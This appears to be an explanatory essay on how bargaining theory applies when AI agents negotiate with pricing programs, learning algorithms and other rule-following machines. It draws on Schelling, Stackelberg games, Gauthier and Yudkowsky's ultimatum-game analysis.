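# How AI agents bargain with bots, automated monitors and other rule-following counterparties

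## What an automated counterparty is and what bargaining with one involves

An automated counterparty is a machine that takes one side of a bargain and makes its moves by applying a rule to its input. Examples include price-setting programs, scripted negotiators, learning algorithms and automated monitors, and an AI agent that buys, sells or negotiates for someone may meet any of them. The standard theory of threats and promises was developed for people and governments, who form expectations about one another, which many machines do not do.

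Suppose an online shop uses a program to price a desk lamp. The program opens at $100, lowers the price by $2 a minute until it reaches $70, and sells to anyone whose bid meets the current price. It uses only the bid and the time. An AI agent shopping for someone who values the lamp at $90 bids $65 and adds a message saying that the offer is final and that it will leave in one minute. A shopkeeper who had paid $60 for the lamp might believe the message and accept the bid for a $5 profit. The program compares the bid with the current price of $98 and makes no sale. The agent could have bought the lamp for $70 by waiting fifteen minutes.

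A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Here it is $90 for the buyer and $60 for the shop. The $30 difference is the gain from trade, which exists only if they agree, and bargaining determines how they split it. At a price of $70, the buyer gains $20 and the shop gains $10. The program has no reservation value because it has no preferences. Somebody set its floor at $70, so it will refuse offers between $60 and $70 that both the buyer and the shop's owner would welcome.

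### Schelling's account of commitment

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classical account of how one side gets the larger share. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts with two sides who both know that any price within a certain range is better for each of them than no deal. At any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. Schelling explained that a bargainer concedes "Because he thinks the other will not", while the other holds out because he expects the concession. Each side's expectation depends on the other's, with no natural stopping point.

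His solution was for one side to limit its own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then bring his total cost above $21,000, so he would do better to walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. A commitment, in this sense, is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices to change what another party does.

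Schelling admitted that bets are an artificial device, and he gave more ordinary examples, such as a buyer acting for a board of directors that authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI agent whose payment software refuses anything above a cap is in much the same position. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives the example of generals who burn the bridges behind their own troops, and adds that a commitment wins large concessions only if undoing it is impossible or very expensive. The house bet is therefore weaker than it looks, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, as the lamp buyer with a hard cap of $65 and the program with a floor of $70 have done, neither gets anything.

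How much a commitment gains, and where the gain comes from, is easiest to see in numbers. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, worked through a crisis in which two sides each choose to escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each gets −5. If one does, it gets 1 and the other −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev treats as the reasonable prediction, each side escalates one time in five, and each can expect

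0.04 × (−5) + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × (−1) + 0.64 × 0 = −0.2.

If one side first gives up its option to hold back, it can only escalate. The other side sees this and holds back, because escalating too would give it −5 and holding back gives it −1. The side that committed first gets 1.

All of that improvement, from −0.2 to 1, comes from the other side changing its mind. If the other side is instead a machine that escalates one time in five regardless, burning the bridge yields 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, the same as before. If the machine always escalates, burning the bridge yields −5, compared with −1 for holding back.

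### Threats and promises

A threat is a pledge to penalize the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to reward it if it complies. Slantchev points out that the maker bears a burden when a threat fails or a promise succeeds. In either case, the maker may be tempted not to follow through.

Schelling argued that a threat needs a commitment behind it when the threatener would rather not carry it out. A buyer who says he will go next door, where the price is lower, needs no commitment because he would do that anyway. The lamp agent's message does need one, since leaving gives up a purchase worth $20 to its owner. Promises need support whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat, and Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No corporation wants to be sued, but few people would lend to one they could not sue.

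A threat also depends on a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) argued that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the probability that it follows bad behaviour minus the probability that it follows good behaviour. Suppose a buyer walks out nine times in ten when the seller holds the price, but also three times in ten when the seller cuts it. The threat deters the seller only as much as one carried out six times in ten when the price is held and never when it is cut. If the buyer is equally likely to walk out in both cases, the threat gives the seller no reason to cut the price, however strongly it is worded.

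### The classical conditions

Schelling's work and the literature after it give four conditions for a commitment to change what the other side does:

1. The other side learns of the commitment.
2. It believes that the agent will keep it.
3. It can still change course.
4. It prefers changing course to facing the consequences.

Commitments have failed on each of these points, in life and in fiction. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Slantchev uses as an illustration, the Soviet Union builds a device that automatically responds to any nuclear explosion on its soil, but does not tell the Americans about it. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each of whom may sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

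Making a commitment and getting others to believe it are separate problems. Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that saying the United States will defend its allies does not make it true, and that even when it is true, saying so does not always make people believe it. Visible, irreversible acts are more convincing. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins gives an example from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. The other driver can see that the first car will go straight, and swerves.

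That works because the other driver can still steer. Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe how a commitment leaves the other party with the final opportunity to avoid the bad outcome. If the other driver has already thrown out their own steering wheel, the commitment guarantees a crash. A commitment also fails if it demands more than the other side could accept. When a buyer commits to paying at most $55 for something that cost the shop $60, the shop can still change course but has no reason to.

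In the classical sense, a commitment is credible if the other side has reason to believe the agent will carry it out. Learning of a commitment, believing it and preferring to give way all depend on the other side having a mind, since even the preference rests on comparing the outcomes it expects. Only the ability to change course applies unchanged to a machine. A program that reads a bid and a clock can't hold beliefs about whether the agent will follow through. It applies a response rule, which maps its inputs to its moves, so a commitment can affect it only by changing an input.

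Schelling observed that a threat cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. He listed genuine ignorance among the best defences a threatened party can have, provided the threatener knows about it in time. A simple pricing program always has this defence because it cannot understand threats.

### The Stackelberg value

Game theorists measure what commitment is worth by the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other side then chooses its own best response. The name comes from models of two competing firms in which one sets its output before the other. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explained it with this small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016). The agent picks the row, the other side picks the column, and the agent's payoff is listed first.

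| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the agent plays Up, which pays 1 more than Down in either column. The other side foresees this and plays Left, and both get 1. If the agent can bind itself to Down, the other side does better with Right, and the agent gets 2. The agent does even better if it can bind itself to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The other side then expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it still plays Right, and the agent expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities move closer to even, the agent's payoff approaches 2.5, the Stackelberg value. Conitzer notes that announcing Down without being bound to it does not help, because the agent would switch to Up afterwards and the other side knows that.

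The definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that the column player responds as well as it can. A program may not, so an agent facing one can get less or more than that value. If the program always plays Left, the agent gets 0 by committing to Down and 0.49 by committing to the 49–51 mixture, but would get 1 by simply playing Up. If the program always plays Right, the agent gets 3 by playing Up without any commitment, which is more than the Stackelberg value.

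It also assumes that the other side sees the commitment exactly. Someone who has watched ten rounds cannot tell a 51% habit from a 49% one, and the best response in this game depends on which it is. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies commitments that the other side knows only from a limited number of observations, and gives an example in which the power to commit disappears completely. In another of its examples, a zero-sum game, limited observation helps the committing player, who can get more than the Stackelberg payoff, though the margin shrinks exponentially as observations increase.

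More data would not close every such gap. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) groups a player's strategies into sets whose members look identical to the other side, which can see how often the player draws from each set but not which strategy it picks within the set. The lamp program is an extreme case. An agent's policy is its full plan for what it would do in every situation, and the program cannot distinguish between two policies that send the same bids at the same minutes, whatever caps, bets or abandoned options lie behind those bids.

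### Sorting counterparties by what their rule reads

It therefore makes sense to classify machines by their inputs more than by their sophistication, since a complex program may take in very little information about the agent it is bargaining with.

| What the rule reads | Kind of counterparty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the agent does | Fixed-demand machine | A listing at $70 that never changes |
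| The clock and current offers | Program that concedes by formula | The lamp seller |
| Past rounds | Learning algorithm | A program that sets today's price by what sold at which price before |
| The agent's code | Code-reading program | A trading program that inspects the other program before it moves |
| A test of the agent's conduct | Automated monitor | A system that suspends an account after a third late payment |
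| Messages in ordinary language | Language-model agent | A sales chatbot that haggles by text |

Language-model agents fit the scheme least well. Such a counterparty would take in the lamp agent's message about leaving in one minute, and its reply could depend on the deadline, the reason given for it, or signs that the buyer is bluffing. It may form some picture of the other side, and to that extent the classical conditions may apply to it much as they do to a person, but only testing the particular system can show how far. It might give way to a bare assertion that a shopkeeper would dismiss, or ignore a cap that is real. In a mixed design, where a language model writes the messages but ordinary code enforces the $70 floor, a persuasive message can change the tone of the conversation without changing the price.

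### The machine and its operator

Each of these machines has an operator, the person or firm that chose its rule, gains or loses from it, and can change it. Unlike the machine, the operator has a reservation value, expectations about buyers, and the ability to reconsider.

An operator can commit itself to a position by putting a machine in charge. Schelling noted that a negotiator is in a strong position when the other side can see that he has instructions he cannot change. He mentioned trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so robbers can see that threatening the driver is pointless. Similarly, a shop that lets a program refuse every bid under $70 leaves the buyer with the last clear chance to save the deal, provided the buyer knows how the program works. Slantchev calls the general device automatic fulfilment and warns that a system nobody can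 stop will also act on a false alarm. The lamp shop has a milder version of this problem, since it loses every sale between $60 and $70.

An operator can also respond where the program cannot, though more slowly. Suppose 1,000 buyers a month want the lamp and value it at $90. Some use agents with a hard cap of $65, and the rest wait for the floor price and pay it. If 100 buyers have capped agents, the $70 floor earns the shop 900 × $10 = $9,000, while a $65 floor would earn 1,000 × $5 = $5,000, so the operator keeps the $70 floor. If 600 do, the $70 floor earns $4,000, and the operator does better to lower it to $65. Lowering the floor becomes more profitable once more than half the buyers have a cap. The operator's decision also depends on beliefs, which played no part in the exchange with the program. An operator who suspects that the caps would be raised after a month of refusals has a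 reason to keep the floor at $70 and find out.

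## Checking whether a commitment can change what the counterparty does

The classical conditions concern what the other side knows, believes, can do and prefers. When the other side is a machine, two simpler conditions can replace them. The commitment has to change an input the machine reads, and the machine's rule has to produce a different move for the new input. Anyone who knows the inputs and the rule can check both conditions before bargaining starts, and someone who doesn't can often find out by testing the machine.

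Let r be the machine's response rule, and let x and x′ be the inputs the machine would receive without and with the commitment. The commitment has an effect only if r(x′) differs from r(x), which requires x′ to differ from x. If the machine randomises, r gives the probability of each move, and the commitment has to change those probabilities. The effect could still hurt the agent, so the commitment is worthwhile only if the agent earns more by keeping it than it could have earned without it.

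The first classical condition is that the other side learns of the commitment. For a machine, this means it must read the commitment, or something the commitment alters, before making its move. The second condition, belief, is replaced by whatever check, if any, the machine runs on its input, and that check may be strict or lax. The third condition is that the other side can still change course, which a machine can do if some input that the agent can still bring about would produce a different move.

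The fourth condition changes most when the counterparty is a machine. A larger penalty makes a stronger threat against people because they give way when refusing would leave them worse off. But a machine gives way only when its rule produces that move, so the size of the penalty matters only if the rule takes it as an input. The lamp program, for example, rejects some bids that would profit its owner, and a carelessly written program could accept a bid that loses its owner money.

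### One game of Chicken against five machines

The game of Chicken shows how much depends on the rule. The agent and the machine each insist or yield, with these payoffs (the agent's first, and the machine's going to its operator):

| | Machine yields | Machine insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Agent insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that commits to insisting gets 5 against a person who sees and believes the commitment, because the person must then choose between getting 1 and getting 0.

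Suppose instead that the agent faces a machine that always insists. The agent earns 0 if it commits to insisting and 1 if it yields. Its commitment can't change this machine's move, though it may have other reasons to refuse such a demand.

If the machine always yields, the agent gets 5 by insisting, whether or not it makes a commitment. An agent that announces a commitment and then gets 5 can therefore look like a skilled negotiator, and only a trial without the announcement would show that the announcement made no difference.

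A machine could be programmed to yield if it receives a message containing the word "committed" and to insist otherwise. An agent that sends the message earns 5 whether or not it has restricted itself, while an agent that binds itself to insist but sends no message earns 0.

A fourth machine records the agent's moves and uses p, the share of past rounds in which the agent insisted, as the probability that the agent will insist in the next round. It then makes the move with the higher expected payoff. Insisting gives the machine an expected payoff of 5(1 − p), and yielding gives it p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, so it yields when p is above two thirds.

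If the agent has insisted in 5 of the first 10 rounds, five more rounds of insisting bring its record to 10 in 15, exactly two thirds, where the machine's two moves tie. If the machine insists when there is a tie, the agent needs a sixth round, which takes the record to 11 in 16, and the machine yields from the next round on. The agent gets 0 points in each of those six rounds, when yielding would have given it 1, and then gets 5 a round. Counting from the first of the six, the plan beats steady yielding if the game lasts at least eight rounds (10 points against 8). With a longer history, the plan takes longer to come out ahead. From a record of 50 in 100, the agent needs 51 rounds at 0 points, and the game has to last at least 64 more rounds for the plan to beat steady yielding.

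A binding commitment to insist does not shorten the agent's wait, because an agent that insists every round leaves the same record whether or not it is bound. The commitment could help only by stopping the agent from giving up after round four.

Before moving, the last machine reads the agent's program, and it yields only if that program cannot yield. Messages and private promises to third parties do not change its move. The agent gets 5 if its program contains a restriction that prevents it from yielding and that the machine can read. Without one, the machine insists and the agent can get at most 1.

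| Machine | Agent has bound itself to insist, sends no message | Agent is free, sends the message "committed" |
|---|---|---|
| Always insists | 0 | 1 |
| Always yields | 5 | 5 |
| Reads messages | 0 | 5 |
| Reads the record | 0 for six rounds, then 5 | The same if it insists every round |
| Reads the code | 5 | 1 |

### Being bound, being believed and having an effect

An attentive human opponent usually believes a commitment only if it is real, and the commitment usually works only if the opponent believes it. With the five machines, a commitment's being real, being believed and working need not occur together. The message-reading machine gives way to an agent that has not bound itself and holds out against one that has. Only the record-keeping machine has anything like a belief, which is a forecast of the agent's next move, and it would make the same forecast if no commitment existed.

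In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) had pairs of participants in Copenhagen divide 100 points, with new random pairings in each of 15 rounds. Player A made a demand, then player B made one, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than 100. Before A made a demand, B could irrevocably choose not to see it. If B did so, B couldn't adjust to A's demand, so A has good reason to demand only half the points.

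In one version, A learned whether B had chosen to look. A demanded an average of 49.6 points from Bs who would not look and 63.3 from those who would. The blind Bs earned 46.3 points and the others 31.2. In another version, B's choice was just as irrevocable, but A did not learn of it. A demanded 59.9 points on average, and the blind Bs, who still tended to ask for about half, earned 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked. Because the Bs chose for themselves whether to look, differences between people may account for some of the gap. Still, committing not to look went from helping B to hurting B once A no longer learned of it. Participants took a while to learn the benefit of not looking. Even when A knew B's choice, over 60% of Bs looked at the start, and fewer than 15% did by the end.

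In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the corresponding point about threats. It is best to appear disposed to carry out one's threats while actually remaining prudent, but someone whom others can see through may have to acquire the disposition itself. With the message-reading machine, an agent can create the appearance with one word. A rule like the machine's is unlikely to last if its operator is watching, because the operator collects 1 from every agent that has learned the word, whereas a machine that always insisted would collect 5 from any agent that knew its rule.

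### When a cooperative disposition pays

Detection matters for promises too. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered situations where each side gains by taking advantage of the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Two agents who each maximise their own payoff do not cooperate in these situations. Gauthier proposed the constrained maximiser, an agent that keeps fair agreements with others of its kind even when it would gain more by breaking them, and does not cooperate with anyone else.

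In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest payoff one can get in practice from dealing with others who have it. Second, once one has it, it is rational to act on it towards them. McClennen (2009) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Mintoff describes these as requiring that others be cooperative enough and know enough about one another's dispositions.

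Gauthier distinguished three cases. If agents are transparent, they can all see each other's dispositions, and constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and never with a cheat. If agents are opaque, nobody can see anyone else's disposition, and being a constrained maximiser brings no reward. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty.

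For translucent agents, the result depends on rates of detection. Let the payoffs be 0 for cooperating with a cheat, 1 when nobody cooperates, 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for cheating a cooperator. A share r of the population has the cooperative disposition. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability p. A cooperator mistakes a cheat for one of its own, and loses by it, with probability q. In all other meetings, each side gets 1. The expected payoffs are then

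cooperator: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

cheat: 1 + 2rq

and the cooperator does better when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r.

If half the population is cooperative, cooperators do better than cheats only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Let p be the probability that two cooperators recognise each other and q the probability that a cheat fools a cooperator. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the cooperator's expected payoff is 1.3 and the cheat's is 1.2. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the cooperator's is 1.15 and the cheat's is 1.3, so the cooperator does worse. If only one agent in ten is cooperative, p/q has to exceed 11.

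Whether an agent is transparent or opaque depends on what is reading it. An AI agent with published code is transparent to a program that can analyse the code, but completely opaque to the lamp program. Unlike Gauthier's people, a builder can often estimate p and q by sending agents of both kinds to the counterparty and tallying how it treats each kind.

Parfit rejected the second step of Gauthier's argument. He argued that even if it is better to be a threat-fulfiller among people who can see through one another, this does not make it rational to carry out the threat when the time comes. The dispute matters less for an agent with a restriction in its software, because the restriction applies whether or not the act is rational. The agent's owner still has to decide whether to install the restriction, and the detection rates are directly relevant to that decision.

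### Predicting an agent that is predicting you

Gauthier's transparent agents know each other's dispositions. Game theorists often make a stronger assumption, that each player foresees what the other will do. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls this the Mutual Predictability Assumption: a rational player is convinced that, by the time she works out what to do, her opponent will already expect it. Edward McClennen had objected that the assumption leads to an absurd rule, under which a player in a simultaneous game acts as if she were moving first. Gibbard agreed that the rule is absurd but denied that it follows, because the assumption has two readings and only one of them is acceptable.

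The acceptable reading treats her choice as evidence of what he expects: "If I am going to insist, then he expects me to insist." This is reasonable if she is sure that both players will find the rational move. The other reading is about what would happen if she acted differently: "If I were to insist, he would expect it." She isn't entitled to assume that, because if yielding is the rational move, her opponent expects her to yield and would be surprised if she insisted.

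Gibbard gave an example in which he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at sums, so he can truly say that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. Preferring $130 to $125 would still be a silly reason to mark $130.

The same mistake in Chicken produces a crash. With the payoffs above, a player following the absurd rule expects 5 from insisting, because the other side's best reply is to yield, and 1 from yielding, because the other side's best reply is to insist. Both players therefore insist, and both get 0. The standard requirement compares a player's moves while holding the other side's move fixed. If the other side yields, insisting beats yielding by 5 to 3, and if the other side insists, yielding beats insisting by 1 to 0. Either move can therefore be part of an equilibrium,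 and the requirement doesn't lead both players to insist.

A commitment can change what a machine does only if the machine's move depends on the agent's current policy. This is true of a machine that reads the agent's program once it is final and before making its own move, because a different program would have given it different input. A machine that forecasts from logs of last year's agents may predict the current agent correctly nine times in ten, but its forecast won't change if the owner installs a restriction today. A good record of prediction is therefore weak evidence that a commitment will work. A much better test is to change the agent's policy and watch whether the machine's move changes.

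Two agents that can read all of each other's code still may not both be able to predict each other. Gibbard imagined two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap and then jump on one foot. The first tries to match the second's foot, and the second tries to avoid a match. Each robot can read the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one robot must reason too weakly to predict the other in time.

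### Observation with errors

A machine may read the right thing and read it wrongly. According to Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, even a slight chance of error in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. A small game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built to test the claim shows the reasoning. The leader chooses S or C, then the follower does, with these payoffs in German marks, the leader's first:

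| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by copying the leader. If she sees his move perfectly, he plays S, she copies him, and he gets 4.80. If she can't see his move, C is better for him whatever she does, so both play C and he gets 3.20, which is 1.60 less.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he has played S, she treats a signal of C as a mistake and plays S regardless. The leader then does better by switching to C, which gives him 6.40, so she was wrong to be certain. If she is certain that he has played C, she ignores the signal and plays C, and he can do no better than C. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it gives the leader 3.20, the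 same as if she had seen nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out randomised strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the chance of a wrong signal. The follower plays S whenever the signal reads S, and after a signal of C she plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). She has a reason to respond to the signal because the leader occasionally plays C. With ε at 1%, the leader plays S 99 times in 100 and expects a payoff of about 4.78, almost all of the original 4.80. With ε at 10%, he expects 4.60.

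Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. They found that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one reasonable outcome of the game without noise has close counterparts when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller's experiment also went against Bagwell's prediction. In each of three treatments, 20 leaders played five rounds against changing followers. The signal was always right in the first treatment, wrong 1% of the time in the second and wrong 10% of the time in the third. The number of leaders choosing S went from 15 to 14 with perfect signals, from 13 to 19 with 1% noise and from 7 to 14 with 10% noise. In a further ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, and in the noisy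 treatments they played C after a signal of S in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders learned this and committed accordingly. The groups were small, consisted mostly of economics students and had only two moves to choose from. Huck and Müller thought a larger set of moves might lead to results somewhere between the two predictions.

Many simple programs treat input as these followers did. Against a program that always copies its signal, the leader expects 4.80 − 3.20ε from S and 3.20 + 3.20ε from C. S is better as long as the signal is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and neither side has to randomise. Bagwell's argument requires a follower whose firm view of the leader overrides the signal. Some machines work that way, such as a program that discards unusual readings as errors. If an agent rarely makes a particular commitment, such a program may discard it too.

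Observation can also cost money. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy showed that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is sure what the leader has done gains nothing by paying to look, and if she doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep to his commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players make mistakes but still choose better moves more often than worse ones. It also does in Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy and there is an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. When the counterparty is a machine, its operator usually decides whether to pay for a check on the agent's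 code or account history. If almost every agent has the same restriction, the check saves the operator very little, and the operator may drop it.

### Credibility depends on the audience

The machines discussed so far have fixed inputs, but more capable systems may be able to choose what they read, which would make that choice part of the bargaining. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource in two phases. In the first, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and acquiring new abilities. This phase ends when each knows the single program that the other has committed to. In the second, the programs state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If Alice's program insists on 50% and Bob's on 70%, they carry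 out those fallback plans, which may mean a fight.

DiGiovanni defines credibility relative to the agents that a commitment has to convince, so the same commitment can be credible to one counterparty and not to another. For example, if an agent's code passes an audit on a trusted server, its commitment is credible to counterparties that can query the server, but not to others. A commitment that doesn't have to convince anyone automatically counts as credible.

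Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime Bob could commit to a high demand, which would benefit him only if it could influence her. She can remove his reason for doing so by closing the channel through which his commitment would influence her and letting him see that she has closed it. The blind players in Poulsen's experiment made a simple version of this move, and it worked when the other side knew about it. But Bob may close his channel too, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. Something similar happened in the experiment when A did not know that B was blind. Those pairs kept only 45.2 of the 100 points between them, compared with 92.4 when A knew.

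Choosing to look can also lead the other side to demand more. In Poulsen's study, when B chose to see the demand and A knew it, A asked for 63.3 points on average. In a version where B had no choice but to see the demand, A asked for 60.2. Poulsen suggested that A took the choice as a sign that B would accept a poor share.

DiGiovanni's model is a theoretical sketch that leaves out partly credible commitments, private information, reputation and the choices of human developers. It does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so it suits encounters between systems that have never met.

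Anni Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) is less confident that AI systems will be able to convince one another. It defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own. Early work in AI safety often pictured systems that check each other's source code. Leskelä doubts that this would work for systems built like today's, whose large learned networks may remain as hard for other machines to read as brains are for people. AI systems trained in very different ways could even be worse than humans at judging each other's honesty.

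However, a counterparty that reads an agent's code may not need to understand all of it. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014) studies two players who can each see only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. In theory, this is enough to support payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible division that gives both players at least what they could secure alone. In Chicken, the code-reading machine has to check only whether the agent belongs to the class of programs that never yield.

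An agent too opaque for outsiders to understand can put its commitment in a separate device that is simple enough for them to understand, such as an automatic retaliation system. Leskelä points out that the agent is still there after building the device, and may have arranged the device's surroundings so that it can escape the commitment. Simple devices also can't express most of the contracts that two parties might want.

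Leskelä also argued that threats and cooperation may need different mechanisms. Proving a commitment often takes work from both sides. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will help verify it, but the target of a threat has little reason to work at verifying something it would then have to take seriously. Crude automatic devices are an exception, because they can make a destructive threat plain without the target's help. The operator of a bargaining machine has the same incentives when deciding what the machine will read. The operator gains by letting it confirm that a buyer has placed the money with a third party, and loses by letting it confirm that a buyer can't pay more than $65. Agents should therefore expect to find more machines that can register a promise than can register a threat.

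## Answering a machine that makes one fixed demand

A fixed-demand machine never changes its demand, so an agent that meets one can only take what the demand leaves or walk away. Economists study this choice with the ultimatum game, which two players play once. The proposer suggests how to split $10, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player gets the suggested share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

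*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats the game as a model of dividing the gain from a trade when neither side has anyone else to deal with. If a lamp cost the shop $60 and is worth $90 to the customer, a fixed price of $87 is like an offer of $1 out of $10, because the customer gets $3 of the $30 gain.

### A rock with "$9" painted on it

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the total is $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the simplest kind of machine that makes one fixed demand. The most the other player can get is $1, because naming any more would push the total above $10.

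The case for taking the $1 is that nothing the agent does will change the number on the rock, and $1 is better than nothing. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, the agent should take it, and a responder who has just been offered $1 by a person should accept for the same reason. But a proposer who knows the responder reasons this way will offer $1 every time.

The case for refusing depends on somebody having painted the rock. If people paint rocks because agents pay up, an agent that pays gives them a reason to paint more. Logical decision theory, the "LDT" of the title, is a family of theories that judge a choice as the output of a policy that others may have predicted. On this view, a refusal can be worth more than the dollar it gives up, because the policy behind it affects which demands people make. Yudkowsky applies this only to demands that somebody designed,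 so a farmer shouldn't turn down a poor harvest as if it were an unfair offer.

People in experiments seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites work by Falk and colleagues in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses the rock to argue that no agent does best in every situation. If an agent always names $1 against the rock, the rock gets $9, while a copy of the agent playing against it can average at most $5, because two copies in a symmetrical game must expect the same amount. If the agent sometimes names more than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock, and a rock with "$1" painted on it would do better.

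Commenters on the post objected that a rock gains nothing by winning, so the agent's real opponent is whoever painted it. The post accepts that nobody can exploit the result by turning into a rock, because an agent can give a natural rock $9 and still refuse a robot that someone built to demand $9.

### Accepting just rarely enough

Refusing every offer below $5 would remove the proposer's reason to make a low offer. But if the proposer thought $4.99 was fair and the responder thought $5 was, both would get nothing. Yudkowsky suggests instead accepting unfair offers at random, just rarely enough that the proposer gains no more on average than from a fair split. He proposed this informally, without deriving it from a formal theory.

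Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair and accepts an offer of q dollars with probability p. The proposer expects p × (10 − q), which is less than $5 as long as p is less than 5/(10 − q). The responder should therefore accept $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time and $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Yudkowsky's suggested formula,

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01,

keeps p just under the limit and makes the proposer's expected income fall a little further as the offer gets worse. An offer of $4.99 still succeeds 99.8% of the time. The table compares the formula with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment with human responders.

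| Offer | Formula accepts | Proposer then expects | Responder then expects | People accept | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject low offers much more often than the formula prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. If most responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 70%, a proposer who offers $3 expects to make $4.90 from each of them. But if doves accept it with probability 90%, he expects $6.30 from each dove. Once more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 is more profitable than offering $5, unless the other responders refuse $3 more often.

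The same calculation works for other bargains, but the limit on how often the agent should yield depends on how much the demander loses when refused. In the earlier game of Chicken, a machine that always insists earns its operator 5 if the agent yields and 0 if they crash, while both sides get 3 if both yield. An agent that regards 3 each as fair should yield slightly less than 60% of the time. If the operator's payoff from a crash were −100 instead of 0, the limit would rise to 103/105, or about 98%, because even a small risk of a crash would cancel the operator's gain from insisting.

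The rule ignores the agent's own losses, which can be very large. Suppose a crash gives the agent a payoff of −100 and the operator 0. The rule still has the agent refuse two times in five, so its expected payoff is about −39, compared with 1 if it always yields. To justify following the rule, the agent would need strong evidence that its refusals prevent future demands.

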